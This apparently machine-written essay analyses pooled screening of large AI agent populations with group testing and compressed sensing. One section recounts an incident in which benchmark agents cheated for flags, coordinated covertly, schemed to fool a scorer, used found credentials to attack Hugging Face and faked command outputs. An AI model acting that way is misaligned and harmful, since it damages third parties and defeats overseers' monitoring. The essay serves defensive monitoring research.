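# Pooled screening for rare unsafe AI agents: group testing, compressed sensing and their limits

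## The problem and the argument for pooling

Pooled screening, which statisticians usually call group testing, finds a few defective items in a large population without testing every item separately. To screen blood this way, a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture once. If the result is negative, the laboratory clears everyone in the pool. If it is positive, the laboratory goes back to the individual samples. The method dates from the syphilis screening of American conscripts in the Second World War, and laboratories in several countries used it again during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) describes it as a yes-or-no counterpart of compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that recovers a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a small number of combined measurements.

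AI developers have a similar search problem. They run very large numbers of agents, a few of which may do things nobody wants, and no human staff could read everything the agents write. Pooling might make the search feasible.

Here, an agent is one running instance of an AI system that takes actions, with its own instructions, tools and task. Two copies of the same model working on two tasks count as two agents. An unsafe agent is one that does, or would do, what the screening is meant to detect, such as breaking into other people's computers, cheating on a test or switching off a safety system. Each agent leaves a transcript, the record of what it read, wrote and did in one session. A monitor is a model or program that reads transcripts or other traces of activity and scores them for misbehaviour.

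Suppose a company runs a million agents and a hundred of them are unsafe. The prevalence p, the unsafe share of the population, is then 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. If the company has a monitor check every transcript, it pays for a million checks, 999,900 of them on safe agents. Aldridge and colleagues point out, in the context of syphilis testing, that when nearly every test comes back negative, each individual test yields very little information.

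Real monitors also miss unsafe agents and flag harmless ones. Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive when it should be, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it is positive when it should be negative. (Medical writers more often quote the specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) In the population of a million, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would miss about ten of the hundred unsafe agents and flag about 10,000 harmless agents along with the ninety or so unsafe ones.

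A pool is a set of agents examined together, and a pooled test gives one result for the whole set. Ideally, the result is positive exactly when the pool contains at least one unsafe agent. Suppose the company divides the million agents into 10,000 pools of a hundred. However the unsafe agents are distributed, at most a hundred pools can contain one, so an error-free pooled test clears at least 9,900 pools. The company then tests the agents in the remaining pools individually, at most 10,000 of them. This takes at most 20,000 tests in total, compared with a million if the company tested every agent individually.

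### Whether any, how many, and which

"Finding unsafe agents" can mean at least three different things, and the right design depends on which of them the developer wants.

A developer may only need to know whether any agent is unsafe, for instance before deciding whether to let a new model out of testing. A single perfect pooled test of the whole population would answer this, if such a test existed. Testing a random sample also works fairly well. If a hundred agents in a million are unsafe, a sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

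The developer may instead want to know only how many agents are unsafe. Aldridge and Ellis (2021), in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*, call the medical version of this task surveillance, where the health service wants to know the infection rate but doesn't need to know who is infected. Pooling can help, since some procedures estimate the number of defective items with a number of tests that grows only as the logarithm of the population. But simple random sampling is a strong alternative, and Aldridge and Ellis doubted that pooling would add much to Britain's national COVID-19 survey, which already tested a random sample of individuals.

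Identifying which agents are unsafe requires much more testing. A sample of 30,000 leaves 970,000 agents unexamined, including, on average, 97 of the 100 unsafe ones. Dorfman (1943) started from this distinction in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*. A factory can inspect a sample and reject the whole batch if too many items fail, but a sample is not enough when every defective unit must be removed, as when a single defect can cause a disastrous failure. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, similarly found that AI models that read agents' transcripts are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

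The argument for pooling is mostly about identifying which agents are unsafe. A developer has to know this to stop those agents, revoke their credentials and repair what they did.

### What close checking costs

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how much effort close inspection takes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed that all the agents installed software from the same internal repository, and that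 they could leave messages for one another there in directory names.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early the next morning the same agent discovered that a malicious dataset could make a Hugging Face server return unrelated files. Hundreds of others stopped their own work to help, and about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's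 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype not intended for release.

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to understand what the agents had done and why. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

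Three people could not read that much in six years, let alone six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, and ran twelve sweeps over the full set, each for a particular kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute so that the work could finish. The agents then wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for several sweeps the investigators had no time to read much of the output.

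The cost works out to about $300 a transcript, or $300 million for a million agents. This overestimates the cost of routine screening, because METR was reconstructing a complicated event and an agent on a short task leaves a much shorter record. Even if the twelve sweeps had used the whole $400,000, each would have cost about $25 a transcript, so searching a million transcripts of this length to answer one question would cost $25 million.

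The investigation was also easier because METR did not have to find the 1,200 agents among the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. OpenAI picked out 1,196 of the transcripts by searching for the name of the message board, which was well known by then. Outside volunteers have since searched similarly for other gathering places. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a German researcher who told his own AI agent to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that earlier agents had used. His group says it has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this has not been independently confirmed. Such searches take little effort and work when the searcher knows what the traces look like, but a developer screening for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour does not know what text to search for.

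Spending $400,000 also did not make the results certain. METR caught several of its analysis agents' errors late and expects that it missed others. One agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for tampering led to 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of their own commands, but it missed others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board.

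The investigators also worried about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland description, the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

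METR could not rule out lying either. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part in the events they were investigating. They noticed no specific lie but were not confident that they would have. They also say the job would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, which seems right. Developers of large agent populations are therefore left with imperfect monitors and a strong reason to use them sparingly.

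### Dorfman's proposal

In 1943 the United States Public Health Service and the Selective Service System were testing the blood of every man called up for military service, to weed out those with syphilis. Each sample went through its own chemical analysis. Dorfman proposed mixing the samples in groups of, say, five and analysing the mixture. If none of the five men carried the antigen that marks the disease, one analysis would clear them all. If the mixture tested positive, the laboratory would test each man separately, using blood left over from his original sample. Dorfman said the scheme would save money if the disease was uncommon enough and if examining a group was easier or cheaper than examining its members one at a time. He set aside the possibility of laboratory error, and noted that syphilis tests stay positive even when the antigen is greatly diluted. Historians of the subject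 also give David Rosenblatt some credit for the idea.

In theory, the proposal is easy to apply to AI agents. Agents replace the men, transcripts or other records of activity replace the blood samples, and a monitor replaces the chemical analysis. A developer would test pools of agents, clear every pool that tested negative and look closely at the rest.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the case for screening agents this way rests on five premises.

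1. Unsafe agents are rare. If one agent in four were unsafe, a pool of ten would contain at least one of them about 94% of the time. Nearly every pool would test positive, and the developer would end up checking almost everyone individually after paying for the pooled tests as well.

2. A pooled test costs about as much as a test of a single agent. Dorfman's laboratory would run one analysis whether the tube held one man's blood or five men's. If the price of a pooled test instead rises in step with the size of the pool, ten pools of a hundred cost as much as a thousand single checks, before any follow-up begins.

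3. Errors stay small as pools grow. A negative result releases every member of the pool, so a test that overlooks one unsafe agent among ninety-nine harmless ones lets that agent go without a second look. A false alarm on the same pool sets off a hundred needless checks.

4. Misbehaviour is a stable property of separate agents. The follow-up has to find in one agent what the pooled test found in the group. For that, the agent must still show the fault when the monitor comes back to it, and the fault must belong to that agent and not to something that several agents do only in combination.

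5. Agents do not act on the test. They do not notice that a check is under way and behave well until it ends, alter the records that the monitor reads, or help one another to get through.

If these hold, a developer can identify the unsafe agents in a large population for a small fraction of what individual checks would cost.

The argument for pooling needs all five conditions. Dorfman's own two, rarity and a cheap pooled test, determine whether pooling saves anything. Whether a negative result can be trusted depends on the test's errors, the stability of the behaviour, and whether the agents behave differently because they are being tested. Dorfman could deal with errors in a sentence and a footnote, and he had no reason to mention the other two, because an infection does not come and go between the test and the retest, and an antigen does not act to avoid detection. For AI agents, each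 of these conditions needs its own evidence. No published study appears to have applied group testing to a population of language-model agents, so most of that evidence has to come from medicine, statistics, signal processing and network security, and from a few experiments on neural networks and language models.

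## How much two-stage pooling saves at each prevalence

We can calculate how rare unsafe agents must be for pooling to save tests if we assume that the tests make no errors and that each agent is unsafe with the same probability p, independently of the others. Neither assumption is true of real agents, but the second does little harm to the estimate of how many tests are needed. Aldridge and Ellis point out that Dorfman's design needs the most tests when the defective members are scattered over many pools, and fewer when they cluster in the same ones.

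### The cost formula

Dorfman's design is known as two-stage pooling. With pools of g agents, the first stage takes 1/g tests per agent. An agent goes on to the second stage, an individual test, if its pool tests positive, which happens unless all g members are safe. The chance that all g are safe is (1 − p)^g, so the expected number of tests per agent is

1/g + 1 − (1 − p)^g.

At a prevalence of 2% with pools of eight, the first stage uses 1/8, or 0.125, tests per agent. All eight members of a pool are safe with probability 0.98^8, about 0.851, so 14.9% of agents need a second test. The total is 0.274 tests per agent, a little over a quarter of the number needed to test every agent individually.

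Larger pools require fewer tests in the first stage and more in the second. When p is small, the chance that a pool contains an unsafe agent is close to gp, and the expected number of tests per agent is close to 1/g + gp. The derivative of this with respect to g is −1/g² + p, which is zero when g = 1/√p. At that size each stage uses about √p tests per agent, for a total of about 2√p. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (Malinovsky and Albert, 2016) cites a 1978 proof by Samuels that the exact optimal pool size is always one or two more than the whole-number part of 1/√p, as long as pooling saves any tests.

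| Prevalence p | Best pool size g | Expected tests per agent | Expected tests for a million agents | Lower bound for any design, a million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0.990 | 990,000 | 881,000 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.821 | 821,000 | 722,000 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.594 | 594,000 | 469,000 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.426 | 426,000 | 286,000 |
| 2% | 8 | 0.274 | 274,000 | 141,000 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.196 | 196,000 | 81,000 |
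| 0.1% | 32 | 0.063 | 63,000 | 11,400 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 0.020 | 20,000 | 1,470 |
| 0.001% | 317 | 0.0063 | 6,300 | 180 |

The number of tests per agent screened follows the square root of the prevalence, so when unsafe agents become a hundred times rarer, two-stage pooling still needs a tenth as many tests. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a developer runs about 200 tests for each unsafe agent found, compared with 10,000 under individual testing. At 0.001%, the figures are more than 600 and 100,000.

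These figures are averages, and the number of tests needed for a small population can differ noticeably from them. In *Conservative two-stage group testing in the linear regime*, Aldridge (2020) simulated two-stage pooling 1,000 times on 1,001 items in pools of seven, with a prevalence of 2.7%. The runs averaged 317.7 tests, compared with 317.2 from the formula, but a tenth of them took about 360 or more. The relative spread shrinks as the population grows. For a million agents in pools of 100, with a prevalence of 0.01%, the average is 20,000 tests and the standard deviation is about 1,000.

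### The fewest tests any design could need

Two-stage pooling is far from the best possible design when unsafe agents are very rare. A counting argument shows a limit on how few tests any design can use. A yes-or-no test has two possible results, so T tests have 2^T possible patterns of results. To identify the unsafe agents with certainty, a design must produce a different pattern for each set of agents that might be the unsafe ones, because we couldn't tell apart two sets that gave the same pattern.

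There are about 10^442 ways to choose a hundred agents from a million. The smallest T for which 2^T exceeds that number is 1,469. A design that uses yes-or-no tests therefore needs at least about 1,470 of them to guarantee finding a hundred unsafe agents in a million, even if it uses earlier results to choose each pool. Accepting some risk of error hardly helps. Aldridge and colleagues give a version of the bound in which the chance of identifying the whole set correctly is at most 2^T divided by the number of possible sets. With 1,458 tests, eleven fewer, that chance is below one in a thousand.

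The bound can also be put in terms of information. A yes-or-no test yields one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one answer is more likely than the other. If each agent is unsafe with probability p, the uncertainty about one agent, called the entropy, is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits,

and any design needs at least H(p) tests per agent on average. Multiplying by a million gives the last column of the table.

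At a prevalence of 10%, two-stage pooling uses only about a quarter more tests than this minimum. At 0.01% it uses nearly fourteen times as many, because most of its test results are nearly certain in advance. A pool of 100 agents has about a 1% chance of testing positive, so testing it yields only about 0.08 bits of information. Cuturi and Vert (2020), in *Exploring Faster Screening with Fewer Tests via Bayesian Group Testing*, explain that someone with one test to run should choose a pool whose chance of testing positive is as close to 50% as possible. With one unsafe agent in 10,000, that pool would contain about 6,900 agents. Two-stage pooling cannot benefit from pools this large, because half of them would test positive and the developer would then have to test every agent in those pools individually.

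### Repeated splitting

A developer can get much closer to the minimum by dividing a positive pool into smaller pools instead of testing its members one by one. Suppose agents are numbered 1 to 16 and only agent 11 is unsafe.

1. The developer tests all sixteen together. The result is positive.
2. The developer tests agents 1 to 8. The result is negative, which clears those eight and also proves, without another test, that there is an unsafe agent among 9 to 16.
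3. A test of agents 9 to 12 is positive.
4. A test of agents 9 and 10 is negative, so the unsafe agent must be 11 or 12.
5. A test of agent 11 is positive.
6. Agents 12 to 16 are still unresolved. The developer tests these five together, and the result is negative.

This takes six tests, compared with eight for two-stage pooling with pools of four and sixteen for individual testing. *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) gives a general upper bound for this method, which is called binary splitting. Finding d defective members among n takes at most d⌈log₂ n⌉ + d + 1 tests, where the brackets mean rounding up, even if the searcher does not know d in advance. Finding a hundred unsafe agents in a million therefore takes at most 2,101 tests.

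Even this wastes some tests. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) traces the waste to the start of each search, when the pools are so large that they almost certainly contain a defective item and a positive result reveals little. Hwang's generalised binary splitting, published in 1972, begins with smaller groups. A simple version divides the n items into groups of about n/d, so that each contains one defective item on average, and splits only the groups that test positive. With a million agents, each group would have about 10,000 members. Hwang's full procedure is guaranteed to finish within d tests of the counting bound, so it would need at most about 1,570 tests in this example. *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (Aldridge, 2019) analyses a similar algorithm for items that are defective independently of one another. The average number of tests it uses stays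 within 5% of the lower bound at every prevalence up to one half.

The drawback is delay, because the developer cannot choose the next pool until the previous result is in. Running 1,570 tests one at a time takes 1,570 rounds. Searching the groups of 10,000 in parallel would take far fewer rounds, but a group with one unsafe agent could still need 16, and a group with four could need 61. Such delays largely ruled out splitting for COVID-19, where a laboratory test took four to six hours. Aldridge and Ellis thought that many laboratories could manage two rounds in a day, but that more rounds might delay the results too long.

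A developer can also compromise between two rounds and dozens. In a three-round design for the same million agents, the developer tests pools of 484, divides each positive pool into 22 pools of 22, tests those, and then tests every agent in the positive ones individually. By the same reasoning as before, this takes about 6,400 tests on average, less than a third of the two-stage figure. *Group testing with nested pools* (2020) finds that when the number of rounds is unrestricted, the best sequence makes each intermediate pool three times the size of the pools in the next stage. Starting with pools of 2,187 and cutting every positive pool into thirds would take about 2,500 tests and eight rounds. Adding a third round therefore saves about 13,600 tests, and the next five together save about 3,900.

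Splitting also helps in small populations. For 100 people at 1% prevalence, Malinovsky and Albert calculate that two-stage pooling takes 19.6 tests on average. Sterrett's 1957 procedure, which tests the members of a positive pool one at a time until it finds a defective one and then pools the rest again, takes 15.2. The best procedure that always tests within a positive pool before moving on takes 8.3, close to the lower bound of 8.1. Malinovsky and Albert recommend both alternatives where they are practical, but concede that Dorfman's two-stage design is simpler and lets a laboratory run all the second-stage tests at once.

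For AI agents, splitting also depends more on the pooled test than two-stage pooling does. At a prevalence of 0.01%, two-stage pooling needs a test that can detect one unsafe agent among a hundred. Hwang's method needs a test that can detect one among roughly 10,000, at a price that does not rise with pool size. Overlapping pools also save tests, and they avoid most of the delay.

### When pooling stops paying

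Two-stage pooling beats individual testing only if it uses fewer than one test per agent on average. By the formula for expected tests per agent, this requires 1/g to be smaller than (1 − p)^g, or p to be smaller than 1 − (1/g)^(1/g). That limit is 29.3% for pools of two, 30.7% for pools of three and 29.3% for pools of four. It keeps falling as pools get larger, so no pool size saves tests when prevalence is above about 31%.

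A design that adapts to its results can save slightly more tests. Aldridge's 2019 paper includes an algorithm that tests agents in pairs. If a pair tests negative, one test has cleared both agents. If it tests positive, the developer tests the first agent. If that agent is safe, the second must be unsafe, so two tests have classified both. If the first agent is unsafe, that alone explains the pair's positive result, so the second agent's status is still unknown and it goes back into the queue.

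The chance that an agent is safe is q = 1 − p. Each pass uses 2 − q² tests and settles 1 + q agents on average. Pairing beats individual testing when 2 − q² is less than 1 + q, or when p is below (3 − √5)/2, about 38.2%. At this prevalence, a pair is as likely to test negative as a single agent is to test positive, so the two tests are equally informative. Ungar proved in 1960 that above this prevalence no design, with any number of rounds, needs fewer tests on average than testing every agent individually.

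Ungar's result concerns the average number of tests needed to classify every member. For the worst-case number, mathematicians have conjectured a lower cutoff of one third, and *On the Cut-off Point for Combinatorial Group Testing* (1999) proves some results supporting this conjecture. The cutoff does not apply when the aim is only to monitor a disease's spread. *Modelling the Utility of Group Testing for Public Health Surveillance* (2021) describes a pooled strategy that still costs less than individual testing at a prevalence of 38.2%, because it does not need to identify who is infected.

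In practice, two-stage pooling stops being worthwhile well below either cutoff. It saves 18% of the tests when one agent in five is unsafe, and 9% when one in four is. For such a small saving, a developer would have to accept a second round of testing and whatever accuracy the pooled test loses.

### What a wrong guess of the prevalence costs

The best pool size depends on the prevalence p, which a developer screening for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour will not know. Suppose the developer expects 0.1% of agents to be unsafe and uses pools of 32, but 2% actually are. Then 47.6% of the pools test positive, and screening takes 0.507 tests per agent, compared with 0.274 for pools of eight. For a million agents, the developer planned for 63,000 tests but needs 507,000, which is about eight times as many but still only about half the number needed to test each agent individually.

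A worse guess can eliminate the saving. Pools of 317, the best size for a prevalence of 0.001%, would use slightly more than one test per agent if the true prevalence were 2%, because almost every pool would test positive. Two-stage pooling never uses more than 1 + 1/g tests per agent, with the 1/g coming from the first stage, so with large pools even a very bad guess requires barely more tests than testing every agent individually.

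Pools that are too small also waste tests. Malinovsky and Albert (2014), in *A note on the minimax solution for the two-stage group testing problem*, looked for the best pool size to use when nothing is known about p. For each size, they calculated the most extra tests per person it could need compared with the optimal size, and they chose the size for which this number was smallest. That size is eight, which never needs more than about 0.14 extra tests per person. Eight is a poor choice for very rare conditions, because even a few extra tests per person are large relative to the number needed. Pools of eight use 2.1 times the minimum number of tests at a prevalence of 0.1%, and 6.3 times at 0.01%. Even a rough upper limit on p helps. If the developer is sure that p is no higher than 0.1%, the same method gives pools of 64, and if p is no higher than 0.01%, pools of 201.

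Prevalence may also vary within a population. Dorfman noted that among the white men in the first million selectees and volunteers, the rate of syphilis ranged from 0.51% in Wisconsin to 5.05% in Arizona. The formula for the expected number of tests gives a best pool size of 15 in Wisconsin and 5 in Arizona. Using Wisconsin's pool size in Arizona would have raised the expected number of tests per man there from 0.43 to 0.61.

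A developer who tests in batches can correct a bad guess about prevalence early, because the share of positive pools reveals the prevalence. With pools of 32 agents, about 3% of pools would test positive if 0.1% of agents were unsafe. If 2% were unsafe, about ten of the first twenty pools would test positive, and the developer could switch to smaller pools after only twenty pooled tests and follow-up tests on about 320 agents.

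## One-round designs and compressed sensing

A one-round design avoids the delays of repeated splitting. The developer fixes all the pools in advance, puts each agent in several of them and runs every test at the same time. A procedure called a decoder then uses all the results together to infer which agents are unsafe.

### Nine agents in a grid

Suppose nine agents sit in a 3×3 grid, with agent (2,3) in row 2 and column 3. The developer tests six pools, one for each row and one for each column. The pooling matrix for this design has a row for each pool and a column for each agent, and an entry is 1 if that agent belongs to that pool.

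| Pool | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (2,1) | (2,2) | (2,3) | (3,1) | (3,2) | (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Column 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Column 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Column 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

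The simplest decoder, combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit (COMP), clears every agent that appears in a negative pool and treats the rest as suspects. If only agent (2,3) is unsafe in a 3×3 grid pooled by row and column, row 2 and column 3 test positive. The other four pools test negative, which clears the other eight agents, so six tests in one round give the same result as testing all nine agents individually.

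Now suppose that (1,1) and (2,2) are both unsafe. Rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2 test positive. Row 3 and column 3 test negative, which clears five agents and leaves four suspects: (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). Agent (1,2) is safe, but it shares a row with one unsafe agent and a column with the other, so both of its pools are positive. Seven sets of unsafe agents would give these results: either diagonal pair, any three of the four suspects, or all four.

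### Following up the suspects

A developer who has time for a second round can test the suspects individually. In the earlier example of a million agents, a hundred of them unsafe, the agents fill four grids of 500 by 500, whose rows and columns make 4,000 pools. A safe agent remains a suspect only if its row and its column both contain an unsafe agent. The chance is about 4.9% for the row, the same for the column, and 0.24% for both, so about 2,370 safe agents need an individual test, along with the hundred unsafe ones. The total is about 6,500 tests, compared with 20,000 for two-stage pooling. The three-round design with pools of 484 and 22 needed 6,400 tests, only slightly fewer, and took one more round.

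More overlap saves more tests. If each agent belongs to L pools of m agents, then by a formula that Aldridge and colleagues give, the expected number of tests per agent is

L/m + p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^(m−1))^L.

The first term is the number of pooled tests, the second is the number of individual tests of unsafe agents, and the third is the number of individual tests of safe agents whose pools all happened to be positive. For the same million agents, placing each agent in three pools of about 1,050 agents brings the total down to 3,900 tests. Using five pools of 2,400 brings it down to 2,600, and using twelve pools of 6,800 brings it down to 2,100, which is only about 40% above the minimum of 1,470 for any design.

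These savings depend heavily on the second premise, that a pooled test takes about as much work as a single one. A laboratory can put a drop of someone's blood into twelve tubes with little extra work. But if a monitor has to read every transcript in a pool, putting each agent in twelve pools means reading each transcript twelve times, which is far more work than checking every agent once.

### Guaranteed and nearly certain results

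Without a second round, the first-round results alone have to clear every safe agent. A pooling matrix is k-disjunct if, for any k agents, every other agent belongs to at least one pool that contains none of the k. COMP then always gives the right answer when at most k agents are unsafe. The 3×3 grid is 1-disjunct but not 2-disjunct, because one of the two pools containing (1,2) also contains (1,1), and the other also contains (2,2).

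In 1964, Kautz and Singleton published a way to build disjunct matrices. It can be used to screen a million agents when at most a hundred are unsafe.

1. The developer gives each agent its own quadratic polynomial, with coefficients from 0 to 210 and arithmetic modulo the prime number 211. There are 211³, or about 9.4 million, such polynomials, which is more than enough.
2. For each input from 0 to 200 and each output from 0 to 210, the developer forms a pool of the agents whose polynomials give that output for that input. This makes 201 × 211 = 42,411 pools, and each agent belongs to 201 of them.
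3. Two different quadratics agree on at most two inputs, so an unsafe agent shares at most two pools with any given safe agent.
4. A hundred unsafe agents can therefore make at most 200 of the safe agent's 201 pools positive. At least one is negative and clears it.

The best general constructions need on the order of k² log n pools, where n is the number of agents. No design can use far fewer, because a k-disjunct matrix needs at least about 0.864(k + 1)² pools or n pools, whichever is fewer, according to a proof cited by Aldridge and colleagues. For a million agents, this minimum is about 8,800 pools when k = 100 and reaches a million when k = 1,075. A disjunct design therefore saves no tests over individual testing once slightly more than 0.1% of the agents may be unsafe.

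A developer who accepts a small chance of error needs far fewer pools, of order k log n. In the same example, suppose the developer puts each agent into each pool at random with a probability of 1/100. A pool then has about 10,000 members, including one unsafe agent on average, and tests negative about 37% of the time. The chance that a given pool clears a given safe agent is 0.01 × 0.37, or about 0.0037. After T pools, the chance that the agent is still a suspect is about (1 − 0.0037)^T. With 3,755 pools, which is e·k·ln n, COMP leaves about one safe agent as a suspect on average. With 5,000 pools, the chance that it leaves any is about 1%.

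The guaranteed design needs so many more tests because it has to work for every set of a hundred unsafe agents, including the set that is hardest to identify from the pools. Gilbert and others have compared this to facing an adversary who sees the pools and then chooses which items are defective. If the developer draws the pools at random and nothing about the agents depends on the draw, the random design should be good enough.

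However, a random one-round design is sensitive to errors in the estimated prevalence. If 200 agents are unsafe instead of 100, the same 5,000 pools leave about 1,200 safe agents under suspicion. If 1,000 are unsafe, nearly every pool tests positive, so COMP clears almost no agents and the developer learns little except that unsafe agents are more common than expected.

### Using the positive results

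COMP uses only the negative results, but positive ones also carry information. *Group testing algorithms* (Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson, 2013) introduced a decoder called DD, for definite defectives. It first clears agents as COMP does. It then looks for positive pools with only one suspect left, since that suspect must be unsafe, and declares all the other agents safe. If (1,1) and (1,2) are the unsafe agents in the grid, columns 1 and 2 each have only one suspect left, so DD identifies both agents. If (1,1) and (2,2) are unsafe, every positive pool has two suspects, so DD identifies neither.

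Bharadwaja H. and Murthy (2024) point out in *A Probably Approximately Correct Analysis of Group Testing Algorithms* that COMP can err only by flagging safe items, and DD only by missing defective ones. For screening agents, COMP's mistakes are usually less serious, because a second check can clear a safe agent that was flagged, while nobody rechecks an unsafe agent that the decoder has declared safe.

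A third approach is to find the smallest set of unsafe agents that would explain all the results. This makes sense when unsafe agents are rare, but finding that set is computationally hard in large problems. SCOMP, a faster decoder, approximates it. SCOMP starts with the agents DD identifies, then repeatedly adds the suspect that appears in the most positive pools not yet explained. In the 2013 simulations, DD and SCOMP both did far better than COMP, and SCOMP came very close to the smallest-set method.

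For the million agents, the formulas for random pools give about 2,500 tests for DD and 3,755 for COMP. Putting every agent in the same number of pools, instead of leaving the number to chance, cuts both figures by 23%. Tolerating some errors also reduces the number of tests needed. With 2,500 random pools, COMP would fail to clear about a hundred safe agents, few enough to test individually.

### Counts carry more information

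A count-valued test reports how many unsafe agents a pool contains. Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, and two pools, {A, B} and {B, C}. Both pools test positive whether only B is unsafe or A and B both are, so yes-or-no results cannot separate the two cases. Count-valued tests can, because the counts are 1 and 1 in the first case and 2 and 1 in the second.

There are eight possible sets of unsafe agents here. Yes-or-no results produce four different patterns, and counts produce seven. The only two sets with the same counts are {B} and {A, C}, which both give 1 and 1.

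Counts also help with the four suspects in the grid. Each of the four positive pools has a count of 1, which rules out any set of three or four unsafe agents. The unsafe pair must be either (1,1) and (2,2), or (1,2) and (2,1). One more pool along the diagonal, containing (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), identifies the pair because its count is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. If all the pools gave only yes-or-no results, seven sets of unsafe agents would be possible, and a positive diagonal pool would eliminate just one of them.

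In large populations, the minimum number of count-valued tests in a one-round design is about (2k / log k) × log(n/k), a result that *Learning to Ask* (2025) credits to Djackov in 1975. For a hundred unsafe agents in a million, this is 400 tests, a little over a quarter of the minimum for yes-or-no tests. The reduction is not larger because most counts are fairly predictable. A pool of half the agents would usually contain between 40 and 60 of the hundred unsafe ones, so its count yields only about four bits of information. The test would also have to distinguish 50 unsafe agents from 51 in a pool of half a million.

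### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing extends this to unsafe agents that contribute different amounts to a result. The model is

y = Φx + noise.

Here y is the list of results, one for each pool, and Φ is the pooling matrix. The unknown x has one number for each agent, which is zero for a safe agent and larger for an agent that adds more to the result. Ordinary algebra cannot recover x because there are far fewer results than agents, so many different lists would fit the same results. But if x is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero, most of those lists can be ruled out.

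The obvious method is to look for the list with the fewest nonzero entries that fits the results. Ghosh, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *A Compressed Sensing Approach to Pooled RT-PCR Testing for COVID-19 Detection*, note that without noise as few as 2k measurements can be enough for this. The trouble is that the search means trying huge numbers of combinations. LASSO, a standard statistical method, replaces it with an easier problem, which is to choose x to minimise

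½‖y − Φx‖² + λ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

The first part measures how badly x fits the results. The second penalises the total size of x's entries, with a weight λ that the developer sets. This penalty pushes most entries to exactly zero. A computer can find the minimum quickly even for large problems.

The pools {A, B} and {B, C} show why the penalty favours sparse answers. If both results are 1, any list that fits them exactly gives B a value of t and gives A and C 1 − t each. For t between 0 and 1, the penalty is proportional to 2 − t, which is smallest when t = 1 and B alone is unsafe. With a small λ and no noise, LASSO gives almost exactly this answer. If A and C were the unsafe agents, the answer would be wrong and the developer would need more pools.

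The answer can be trusted only if Φ never produces nearly the same results for two different sparse lists. This condition is usually formalized as the restricted isometry property. *Do log factors matter?* (2019) defines the property, which requires Φ, after suitable scaling, to roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector. Recovering k unsafe agents requires the property to hold for vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries, because the difference between two lists with k entries each can have that many. The 3×3 grid fails this condition for k = 2. Its row and column counts are identical for the two diagonal pairs, so subtracting one pair from the other gives a nonzero vector that Φ maps to zero.

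Suitable random matrices have the property with high probability once they have about k log(n/k) rows, up to a constant factor. *Do log factors matter?* calls this number of measurements essentially optimal for recovery that also works when x is only approximately sparse. *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing* (Candès and Plan, 2010) showed that weaker conditions are enough. The main one, incoherence, roughly means that no measurement puts too much of its weight on a few entries of x. Under these conditions, LASSO can recover a sparse x from about k log n noisy measurements.

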